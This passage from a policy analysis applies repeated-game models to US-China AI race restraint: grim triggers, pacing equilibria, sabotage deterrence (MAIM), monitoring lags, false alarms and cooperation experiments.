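With the same payoffs as before, δ(1 − q) must be at least 0.32 for the threat of renewed racing to deter cheating. If δ is 0.9, the threat fails once q exceeds about 65%. More patience barely raises that limit, since even a government that cared about the future almost as much as the present would cheat once q exceeded 68%.

The 65% limit is probably too high. It is based on valuing a decisive lead at 3.2 a year, which still includes the costs of racing and a 20% risk of catastrophe. A country that had already won might face neither. It would then get the full 5 that Gan assigns to survival and complete control, and the threat would fail once q exceeded about 36%.

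The probability q also probably differs between the two countries. America starts ahead in capability and compute, so a secret American advance is more likely to become decisive than a Chinese one. The threat of a race would therefore deter China more than America. China would have reason to ask for a further guarantee, even if both governments were equally patient.

### RAND's model over time

Abraham and colleagues extended their RAND model to many rounds, departing from the standard repeated game because AGI would arrive only once. In each round, the two countries again choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs of the single-round model, which depend on the values of coming first (A) and second (B), the shared danger (k) and the slower country's chance of coming first (x). With probability p, AGI does not arrive,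 and each country collects an interim return from that round's ordinary progress.

Let C′, T′ and R′ be a country's interim returns when both keep to the baseline, when it alone accelerates and when both accelerate. (RAND uses different letters.) If each country must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)/p × [(½ − x)(A − B) − k] < C′ − T′

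The expression in square brackets is the net gain from accelerating alone in a single choice, which is positive in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint then requires C′ to be larger than T′, so careful development would have to bring greater benefits in the meantime than racing ahead while the rival holds back. This could happen if haste led to damaging failures, but a government could hardly count on it.

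Restraint becomes easier when the countries can respond to each other. If both follow a grim trigger, it holds when

k + p/(1 − p) × (C′ − R′) > (1 − p)(½ − x)(A − B) + p(T′ − R′)

The left side is what a country loses by starting a race, and the right side is what it gains from accelerating for one round before its rival reacts. The head start affects which country gets AGI first only if AGI arrives during that round. But the danger k applies whenever AGI arrives, because both countries keep racing after that round.

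In the invented one-shot prisoner's dilemma, accelerating alone gains 2 and costs 1. If the game is repeated without interim returns, the gain shrinks to 2(1 − p) while the cost stays at 1. Restraint then holds as long as 1 − p, the chance of AGI arriving in any one round, is below a half.

If AGI is unlikely in any given round, the interim returns matter most. Restraint then requires little more than that C′ exceed R′, meaning both countries earn more from steady development than from a race. As AGI becomes likelier, the head start matters more and the threat weakens. Two countries might therefore hold back for years and then start racing when the danger is greatest.

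Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of AGI constant over time in their model, though they acknowledge that it may grow as knowledge accumulates. In the model, that chance is also the same whether or not anyone accelerates, so racing doesn't bring AGI any sooner. More seriously for the present question, a breach leaves no lasting lead. Once the rival reacts, each country again has a 50% chance of being first. This makes the threat of a race look like a stronger deterrent than it would be if early gains built on themselves.

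### When capability outruns safety

RAND's model treats the danger as a fixed loss. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes it depend on how far capability is ahead of safety. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed added up over time. A safety threshold, which represents things like progress in AI safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1.

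Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disaster happens, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. Firms are "pacing" when they stay exactly at the threshold, advancing at speed g.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. The results also depend on the effective hazard, which summarizes the danger of an endless race starting at the threshold. It is the constant hazard that would give this race the same value to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does.

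| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β), where β is subtracted because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. When the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms would rather race together than pace together, so there is no agreement to keep.

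A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth. When the hazard is higher than this, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. This is because the hazard depends on the most capable firm, so the leader's slowdown keeps everyone safe until the follower catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. The cutoffs are then ½ and 1, and the effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. The leader starts at the safety threshold with its rival slightly behind. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races at once, because this gives it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing.

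But if the rival began pacing once the two were level, the leader's slowdown would be worth about 0.370 by the same formulas. A leader that put the chance of the rival doing this above about 17% should slow down. The threshold is low in this example because the leader loses little by trying.

In this pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the firms stood for countries, America would have to give up its lead before China slowed down. China would much prefer this to a pause that froze the American lead, but many in Washington would see it as losing.

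Starting late also makes pacing harder. If capability is already far enough above the safety threshold, the firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even under a strategy that would have led to pacing had they started earlier. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favor pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability.

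Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximize profit, and say only in a footnote that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. Governments presumably care about the deaths a disaster would cause as well as the lost income, which would make pacing easier to sustain. However, the model doesn't allow for a decisive lead, since a firm that falls behind earns less but can always respond. In the main version, each firm also sees the other's progress immediately, and pacing becomes harder to sustain when they add a delay.

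### Renewed racing and trade measures as punishments

Renewed racing is a credible punishment because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Its main drawback is that it hurts both sides. In the example above, it cuts each country's yearly payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, so both would have reason to forgive a breach and return to restraint. A government that expected to be forgiven would be less deterred from cheating. Renewed racing also makes a catastrophe more likely for both countries, including the one that kept its word.

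Trade and chip measures could add to the penalty for a breach. America could tighten its chip controls, and China could restrict exports of rare earths, whose supply it dominates. Suppose such measures lowered the cheating country's payoff by a further 1.0 a year for as long as the race lasted. With δ at 0.9, the threat would then deter a breach until q reached about 76% instead of 65%. If a decisive lead were worth 5 a year, the limit would rise from 36% to 48%.

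Governments can also match such measures to the size of a breach and lift them afterwards, which suits a strategy like tit-for-tat. But chips already in data centres keep working after a ban on new ones, so a country close to a breakthrough might reach it before the ban slowed it down. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it can only threaten to go further. It may have more influence by offering to relax the controls in return for restraint.

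Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong if AGI might give one side a decisive lead, and might have to respond to rather small violations. They see few concrete proposals for such enforcement. Trade measures look better suited to milder agreements, such as shared tests, where a breach is unlikely to decide the contest.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before the rival's lead became decisive. It would use covert sabotage or cyberattacks if possible and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every power expected this, none would have much reason to try to build superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,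 or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and stress that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence only to a limited extent. Nuclear powers threaten to strike back after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act first to stop a rival's AI project from succeeding.

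In the arithmetic above, sabotage reduces q. If a breach had a 90% chance of bringing a decisive lead, the threat of renewed racing would not deter it. But if sabotage stopped the project in time in 28% of the cases that would have brought a lead, q would fall to about 65% and the threat would be enough. If a decisive lead were worth 5 a year, sabotage would have to succeed about 60% of the time. So sabotage could help deter a breach without being very reliable, though this calculation leaves out the risk of war.

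#### Would anyone believe the threat?

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence needs clear red lines that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. Critics of MAIM have doubts about each of these conditions.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line and that MAIM has no obvious equivalent. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, raises the possibility that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step would provoke China. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line. They add that vague threats can deter too, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack and nobody has tested that threat.

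That is a reasonable defence of vagueness when the forbidden act is sudden and drastic. It is less convincing for AI research, which companies may automate gradually. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had exceeded the agreed limit, and a government whose project had exceeded it would have a strong incentive to deny it.

Even a clear line is useless if the rival has no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections are for months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if this line proved too late.

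Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter at all. A government that stops its own project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mild, early sabotage would push a rival towards less dangerous methods, and that defending a project against attack would take money and time. Rehman and colleagues are right if a government gets nothing in return for stopping. Under mutual restraint, however, a government that held back would keep the benefits of the agreement, while one that tried and failed would lose its data centres and probably face a race as well.

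The ability to sabotage may also fade. Hendrycks and Khoja note that today's data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI laboratories is poor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve as the stakes rise, and note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage even in wars between capable states. They also argue that better algorithms and chips will eventually allow frontier training without huge data centres. Deterrence would therefore slow AI development for some time but could not halt it permanently. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

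A state can threaten sabotage only while its rival's projects remain exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes the balance this would require, with security strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the projects. One policy Delaney lists for people who favor MAIM is that America should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to leave the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese spies.

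#### Would it lead to war?

Delaney ranks possible attacks from least to most severe. The list starts with cyberattacks, followed by deniable damage to power and fibre lines, the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from today's relations, and most past sabotage took place in wartime.

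Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about a world in which better security has made the milder attacks useless, leaving missiles as the only way to carry out the threat. One country might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. A leader might also press ahead with development without realizing that the other side considered this intolerable.

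Hendrycks and Khoja think the race itself creates such dangers, because a state that feared domination would be tempted to attack with or without a written doctrine. Agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would at least make its reaction more predictable. Rehman and colleagues object that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for superintelligence is the aggressive act and that stopping it is self-defence.

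The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is good if the alternative is an unrestrained race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race, like MAIM, would make nuclear escalation more likely, and say they cannot tell which is worse. But if the alternative is an agreement that both sides are already keeping, MAIM's threat of sabotage adds the danger that a false alarm could start a war. Under tit-for-tat, a false alarm would instead lead to some years of racing.

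Delaney roughly estimates the chance that, if America leads in AI, China would sabotage its progress and America would back down. The estimate starts with a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if that happened, a 60% chance that America would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how quickly the odds fall when a threat needs several things to go right.

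Delaney also argues that Chinese sabotage would probably provoke America to escalate if China kept racing, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its AI too. Sabotage would then be a way of enforcing mutual restraint rather than a substitute for it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls a similar proposal from 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An attack under a rule that both countries had accepted would still be dangerous, but it would be harder to mistake for the start of a wider war.

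Some analysts at RAND would rather not rely on threats of attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough and still respond, q would fall without anyone threatening a data centre. It is unclear how much resilience that would take, and a country that learned of the breakthrough late would need more.

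## How soon must a breach be seen? Models of monitoring

The threat of renewed racing deters a breach only if the other side would find out about it. In practice, governments find out late and are sometimes wrong. A breach they miss goes unpunished, and a false report may restart the race even though both countries were keeping their word.

A missed breach matters more if the cheating country can keep what it gained. With the yearly payoffs used before (C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0) and a discount factor of 0.9, a country gains 0.7 by cheating for a year. Suppose that cheating gives it no lasting lead but starts a permanent race if its rival notices. The race would lower its payoff by 1.5 a year from the next year on, a loss with a present value of 13.5. Because that loss is about 19 times the gain, a detection chance of just over 5% a year would deter cheating. If a breach could give a country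 a decisive lead, monitors would have to catch it before that happened, and 5% would be far too low.

### False alarms

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied false alarms in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), a paper about cartels. The members of a cartel agree to limit their output to keep the price high, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a member cheats and also if demand is weak. In the model, the firms limit their output until the price drops below a trigger level. They then all produce freely for a set number of periods before returning to the agreement.

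In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms can work this out, but they must still respond to a low price with a price war. If they didn't, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

Two governments would have the same problem. American analysts might see a jump in the power use of a Chinese data centre, which could mean a forbidden training run or just more customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an alarm is 5% a year if both sides hold back and 50% if one cheats. Under the grim trigger, there is a 40% chance that a false alarm starts a permanent race within ten years. This risk lowers the average payoff from restraint, with later years discounted, from 2.5 to 2.03.

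A shorter punishment gives a higher average payoff. With the same figures, a two-year race after each alarm is enough to deter cheating and gives an average payoff of 2.38, while a one-year race is too short to deter it.

But a cartel can go back to its old output after a price war, whereas two countries that raced for two years would keep what they learned. They would return to the agreement with more capable systems, and one of them might have pulled ahead. So the case for short punishments is weaker for AI than for cartels, and false alarms do more harm.

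### How long a lag restraint can survive

In a second version of the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, before a firm can see its rival's progress, because a new capability stays hidden until the rival deploys it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race at speed 1 for a time L while its rival continues at the pace of safety, g. The rival then notices and races too, but the cheat permanently keeps the lead of (1 − g)L it has gained, since both now advance equally fast.

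The longest tolerable lag, L*, is the one at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. Let P(0) be the value of pacing for ever and B(L) the value of cheating with a lag of L, both measured relative to the firm's initial profit. With a discount rate of r,

P(0) = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

where α and β are again the rates at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the hazard has the same value λ whenever capability is above the safety threshold, B(L) is a weighted average of two simpler values:

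B(L) = (1 − E) / (r − α + βg + λ) + E / (r − α + β + λ)

The first fraction, without its weight, is the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. The second is the value of a race that both firms start together. The weight E is e raised to the power −(r − α + βg + λ)L. E is 1 when there is no lag and shrinks towards 0 as the lag L grows. A firm whose cheating goes unnoticed for longer therefore gets closer to the value of racing against a rival that never reacts.

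The table applies these formulas to α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The paper itself gives no values of L*.

| Hazard λ | Pacing | Racing, rival never reacts | Both race from the start | Longest tolerable lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.333 | No limit |

Detection can be slower when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats is itself exposed to the disaster it risks causing. At a hazard of 0.75, the firm gains a fair amount before it is detected, and its rival has to notice within 0.27 time units. At 0.9 the firm gains much less, so the rival has more than twice as long. At 1.0 a firm would have no reason to cheat even if nobody ever found out. Below 0.5, pacing fails however quickly the rival notices.

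We can't convert these lags into months, so only the pattern applies to real cases. A discount rate of 3 would be implausibly high if the time unit were a year, so a lag of 0.27 doesn't mean about three months.

In this version, hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until the firm deploys them. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The lead would then grow faster than (1 − g)L, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by admitting outside evaluators. Even so, racing from the start remains an equilibrium at every lag.

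### Waiting for a rival to stop

Monitors may also have to confirm that a rival has stopped, which is a different task from catching one that has restarted. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. In their model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each continues to profit from what it has built.

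If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race can't go beyond the point at which a firm level with its rival would no longer gain by continuing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. In some equilibria, one firm stops earlier and the other continues a little longer, but still stops short of that point.

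In the second version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, which makes stopping first risky. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still going or the news hasn't arrived. Until the rival learns that a firm has stopped, that firm loses ground and is still in danger from the rival's work. If the news is slow enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

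In the simplest case, with a constant hazard λ greater than α, endless racing becomes an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below rα / (λ − α + β). A larger λ lowers this threshold, so slower news is tolerable when the danger is greater, as in the L* result. The average delay is 1 divided by the arrival rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), endless racing becomes an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds 15 time units.

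#### When each side doubts the other

Next they suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. For a government, this could mean one that thinks the danger is imaginary. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational and would stop if it had good reason to. If the average delay is two time units and the other values stay the same, their formulas give these results:

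| Trust | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low (below 8.7%) | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| Intermediate (8.7% to 17.4%) | Rational firms may stop at once, or may never stop |
| High (above 17.4%) | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them race for ever has an upper limit |

The upper limit falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust it is about 4%. These thresholds are low because a race is so bad in the example. An endless race is worth 1.18 to each firm, compared with 10 if both stop immediately. If the danger were milder, the firms would need to trust each other much more.

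Faster news can hurt when trust is low. The next table shows this for trust of about 8.3%, giving the expected payoff of four plans. In the first two columns, a rational rival stops at an agreed moment. In the last two, it continues until it hears that this firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop at the agreed moment | Go on until news of the rival's stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
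| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 4, stopping at the agreed moment is the best reply to a rival that would do the same. A firm could instead wait for proof, but it would probably wait a long time while the danger continued. With an average delay of 2, proof comes sooner, which makes waiting slightly better than stopping. Neither firm then stops, and the agreement collapses.

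Much faster news also solves the problem. With a delay of 0.5, a firm can risk stopping first because a rational rival will soon learn of it and stop too. At average delays between about 0.56 and about 2.3, every equilibrium is an endless race.

The effect does not imply that governments should withhold information from each other, because it appears only when trust is very low and stops are permanent. If a country could restart after pausing and hearing nothing from its rival, it would risk less by going first. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to resume could support earlier stopping, though such threats could also prolong a race. They are still working on that case.

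### The price of deterring a breach

Gan estimates the value of monitoring using a model in which two countries agree to a 36-month pause, with the leader six months ahead. If the leader halted while the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from diffusion, or learning from the leader's work, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% is the value that makes the model fit them. None of these figures is a measurement of China.

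If the follower cheats, the leader has to discover the breach and restart before the follower overtakes the leader's paused systems. Gan calls the time available for this the response window, w. If the leader discovers the breach within the window, the two countries race and both get R; otherwise, the follower gets T. Monitors discover a breach at a constant rate of m per month, so the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

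A country keeps its word if C is at least as good as this gamble. Writing d for the chance of timely detection,

C ≥ dR + (1 − d)T

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With payoffs of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, the chance has to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%.

This ratio equals the minimum discount factor for the grim trigger because in both cases a breach brings a mixture of T and R, and the ratio is the smallest weight on R that makes the mixture no better than C. The weight comes from the chance of getting caught here, rather than from caring about the years after the breach as it does under the grim trigger.

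The required 32% chance of detection is low. With a 12-month window, it takes only about 0.032 findings per month, a rate at which a breach would go unnoticed for an average of 31 months. Even if that chance should deter the follower, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The leader would therefore be relying on the follower to value the outcomes as the model assumes. If the follower valued a successful breach at 5 instead of 3.2, the required chance would rise to 63%.

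A cautious government might want no more than one breach in ten to succeed. That would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither side would accept in Gan's example. Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while holding back together is worth only 1.5 more than racing (C − R). Neither country will therefore agree to a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Even at the start of the pause, that rate gives only a 49% chance of catching a breach in time.

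The deterrence condition sets a minimum for monitoring (m), and the participation condition sets a maximum. The two limits are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterring a breach requires so much monitoring that the agreement is no longer worth joining.

### Why the window shrinks

The pause in the example stops capability research but not data centre construction. Compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later has more of it and catches up faster. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though its visible advantage stays the same.

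| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement is barely worthwhile at month 18 and stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. A treaty that promised detection within a year would be adequate on the first day. But if a breach began at month 12 and monitors took ten months to find it, the follower would have passed the leader before they found it.

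The limit depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. The two countries would never sign if the cost doubled, but if it halved, the agreement would last at least until month 31.8. The calculation doesn't apply after that month because the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up, but this doesn't necessarily mean cooperation has failed. The limit would also fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart after a finding.

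Countries could also gain time by making the agreement more valuable. The pause would be less dangerous if the follower did as much safety research as the leader and the leader could verify this. Gan estimates that this would move the limit to month 25.5. A cap on compute would work more directly, because in this model the window shrinks only as compute grows.

#### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as conditional on the inputs, not as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and the leader's own window is an assumed 12 months. The model also assumes that every finding is true, so it excludes false alarms. The game covers one round of decisions, without the repeated renewals that could make cooperation easier. The monitoring cost includes only resources, not any secrets that inspectors might learn.

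False alarms alone could make the agreement much less valuable. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% a month, the chance of at least one in three years would be about 30%. If a false alarm turned the whole pause into a race, the gain from the agreement would fall from 1.5 to about 1.04. The two countries would then pay for 30% less monitoring, even though they would need it to be more accurate.

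The assumed danger also matters. The game uses a 10% risk of catastrophe for a completed 36-month pause and 40% for a race, while Gan's own simulation of the scenario gives 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breach early would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, with a 28% risk from racing, the threat is credible from the start, but the two sides gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

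Greater danger can therefore undermine deterrence in Gan's scenario, whereas it helps in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The difference is whether racing in response to cheating adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard depend only on the more advanced firm, so a rival that races after a cheat adds no risk, but in Gan's scenario a second racer adds a great deal. If Gan's scenario is right, a government would need a way to punish cheating other than racing.

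### Does it help if the two sides are close?

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that America should race less as China catches up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent is ten miles away, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

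Close rivals each have a serious chance of losing, so a risk-averse country has more reason to want a truce. Goldstein and Salib also consider the possibility that each step ahead in AI is worth more than the one before. In that case, they say, two rivals at the same level gain the least from extra effort, particularly since each can match the other's investment.

This is a good argument that near-parity makes a truce more attractive to the leader. But the runners can see each other, and neither can secretly run on after they cancel the race. If a rival could advance unseen, the rising value of each step would make cheating more tempting, because the first small gain would lead to larger ones. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about a secret race, and they propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would stay at the frontier, with enough transparency to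 show that neither country had anything better. They don't work out how quickly a hidden rival to that laboratory would have to be detected.

In Gan's model, similar rivals have less time to detect each other's breaches. The table varies one feature at a time and keeps the original monitoring cost.

| The two countries | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
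|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, relying mostly on diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| As in the first row, but the leader would win 60% of control in a race | 12.0 | 2.9 |

If the two countries had equal compute and nothing else changed, the window for detecting a breach would shrink from 12.0 months to 4.4, and monitors would have to make findings about 2.7 times as often to deter one. An agreement could still begin under those conditions if the monitoring cost were halved. If the countries were exactly equal and even the smallest lead was decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough.

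But the last row supports Goldstein and Salib. A follower that expects to do badly from an agreement as well as from a race gains less by keeping its word, and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader is far enough ahead to expect 60% of control, the agreement lasts less than three months. An agreement between equals lasts until month 12.4 if it takes a 12-month lead to win. An agreement is helped when both sides stand to gain equally but hurt when they have equal compute, and these conditions tend to occur together. We can't say in general which effect is stronger.

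The present American lead is a more useful test case than perfect equality. Gan has a formula for a follower that can't learn anything from the leader. Suppose the leader has 16 times as much compute, which is the Institute for Progress's estimate for training, and is six months ahead. The formula then gives a window of about 13 months, and the agreement would hold until about month 15. This is close to the result in the main example, though it relies on the same assumed payoffs and monitoring cost. If China closed the gap in compute, the window would be much shorter, so on this view a pause would be easier to enforce now than after China had caught up.

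### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the country that is behind stops its research while the leader continues and shares its older discoveries. The leader still works toward transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance between the two countries, so this is not a mutual pause, but it does take one country out of the race. The follower also avoids repeating the leader's accidents, because the leader has already tested what it shares.

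In the model, each country makes discoveries by chance while it does research, and neither knows how many the breakthrough will require. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the follower stops research, and the leader shares one earlier discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both race.

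When the benefits of ordinary AI advances are small, a wide gap between leader and follower is enough to prevent a race, because a follower with little hope of winning will drop out or accept the deal. When those benefits are larger and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the gap may have to be in a middle range. In one example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower prefers its chances in a race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. If the benefits of ordinary advances are larger still, no gap makes the bargain work.

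The leader can't keep the follower out of the race with payments alone. After a few years, the leader would be too far ahead to need to keep paying, and the follower would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager claim that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring on both sides. They even suggest that a little cheating by the follower might help, because it would make the deal more attractive to the follower without worrying the leader much. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. Such detection is more plausible while frontier research needs huge data centres than it would be if a small hidden team could make the decisive discovery.

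Beijing seems unlikely to accept a bargain that reserves transformative AI for the United States. Chinese developers can also get part of what America would offer, without giving up anything, by distilling American models. America would have to stop most of that distillation before it could trade technology for restraint. Still, the model shows that a leader with a large lead may see no reason to make a deal. A narrow gap shortens the response window in Gan's pause, but in this model it gives the leader a reason to negotiate.

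### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Monitors who check whether a country has paused will also learn how strong it is, and that knowledge can be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) compares races under different information about national capabilities and examines how the risk depends on how decisive a race is.

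The size of the gap probably matters too. A leader that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to cut back on safety work, while one that learns it is far ahead can take more care. The same report could therefore ease the pressure in one race and increase it in another. This applies when countries are racing and choosing how much care to take. Under an agreement to hold back, they also need information to deter cheating, and Fudenberg and Koh find that earlier disclosure of internal progress helps to do that.

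Whether governments agree on restraint before revealing their capabilities may therefore matter. If two governments revealed their capabilities before agreeing on any restraint, and found that they were nearly level, they might race harder. Inspectors working under an agreement would report the same thing, but each government would then have a way to respond other than racing.

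## Laboratory experiments and war games

Models of repeated play allow both lasting restraint and an endless race. Experiments show which outcome people reach when both are possible.

In a typical experiment, pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each chooses to cooperate (hold back) or defect (advance), then learns what the other chose. After each round, the pair has a fixed chance, say 75%, of playing another. This chance stands in for the discount factor, because players have less reason to care about a round they may never reach. When the game ends, each player starts a new one with a different partner.

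### Which outcome people reach

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. The experiments covered 32 combinations of payoffs and probabilities of another round, including some one-shot games. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round of a game.

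| Type of game | A player's 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is also "risk dominant" | 54% | 56% | 63% |

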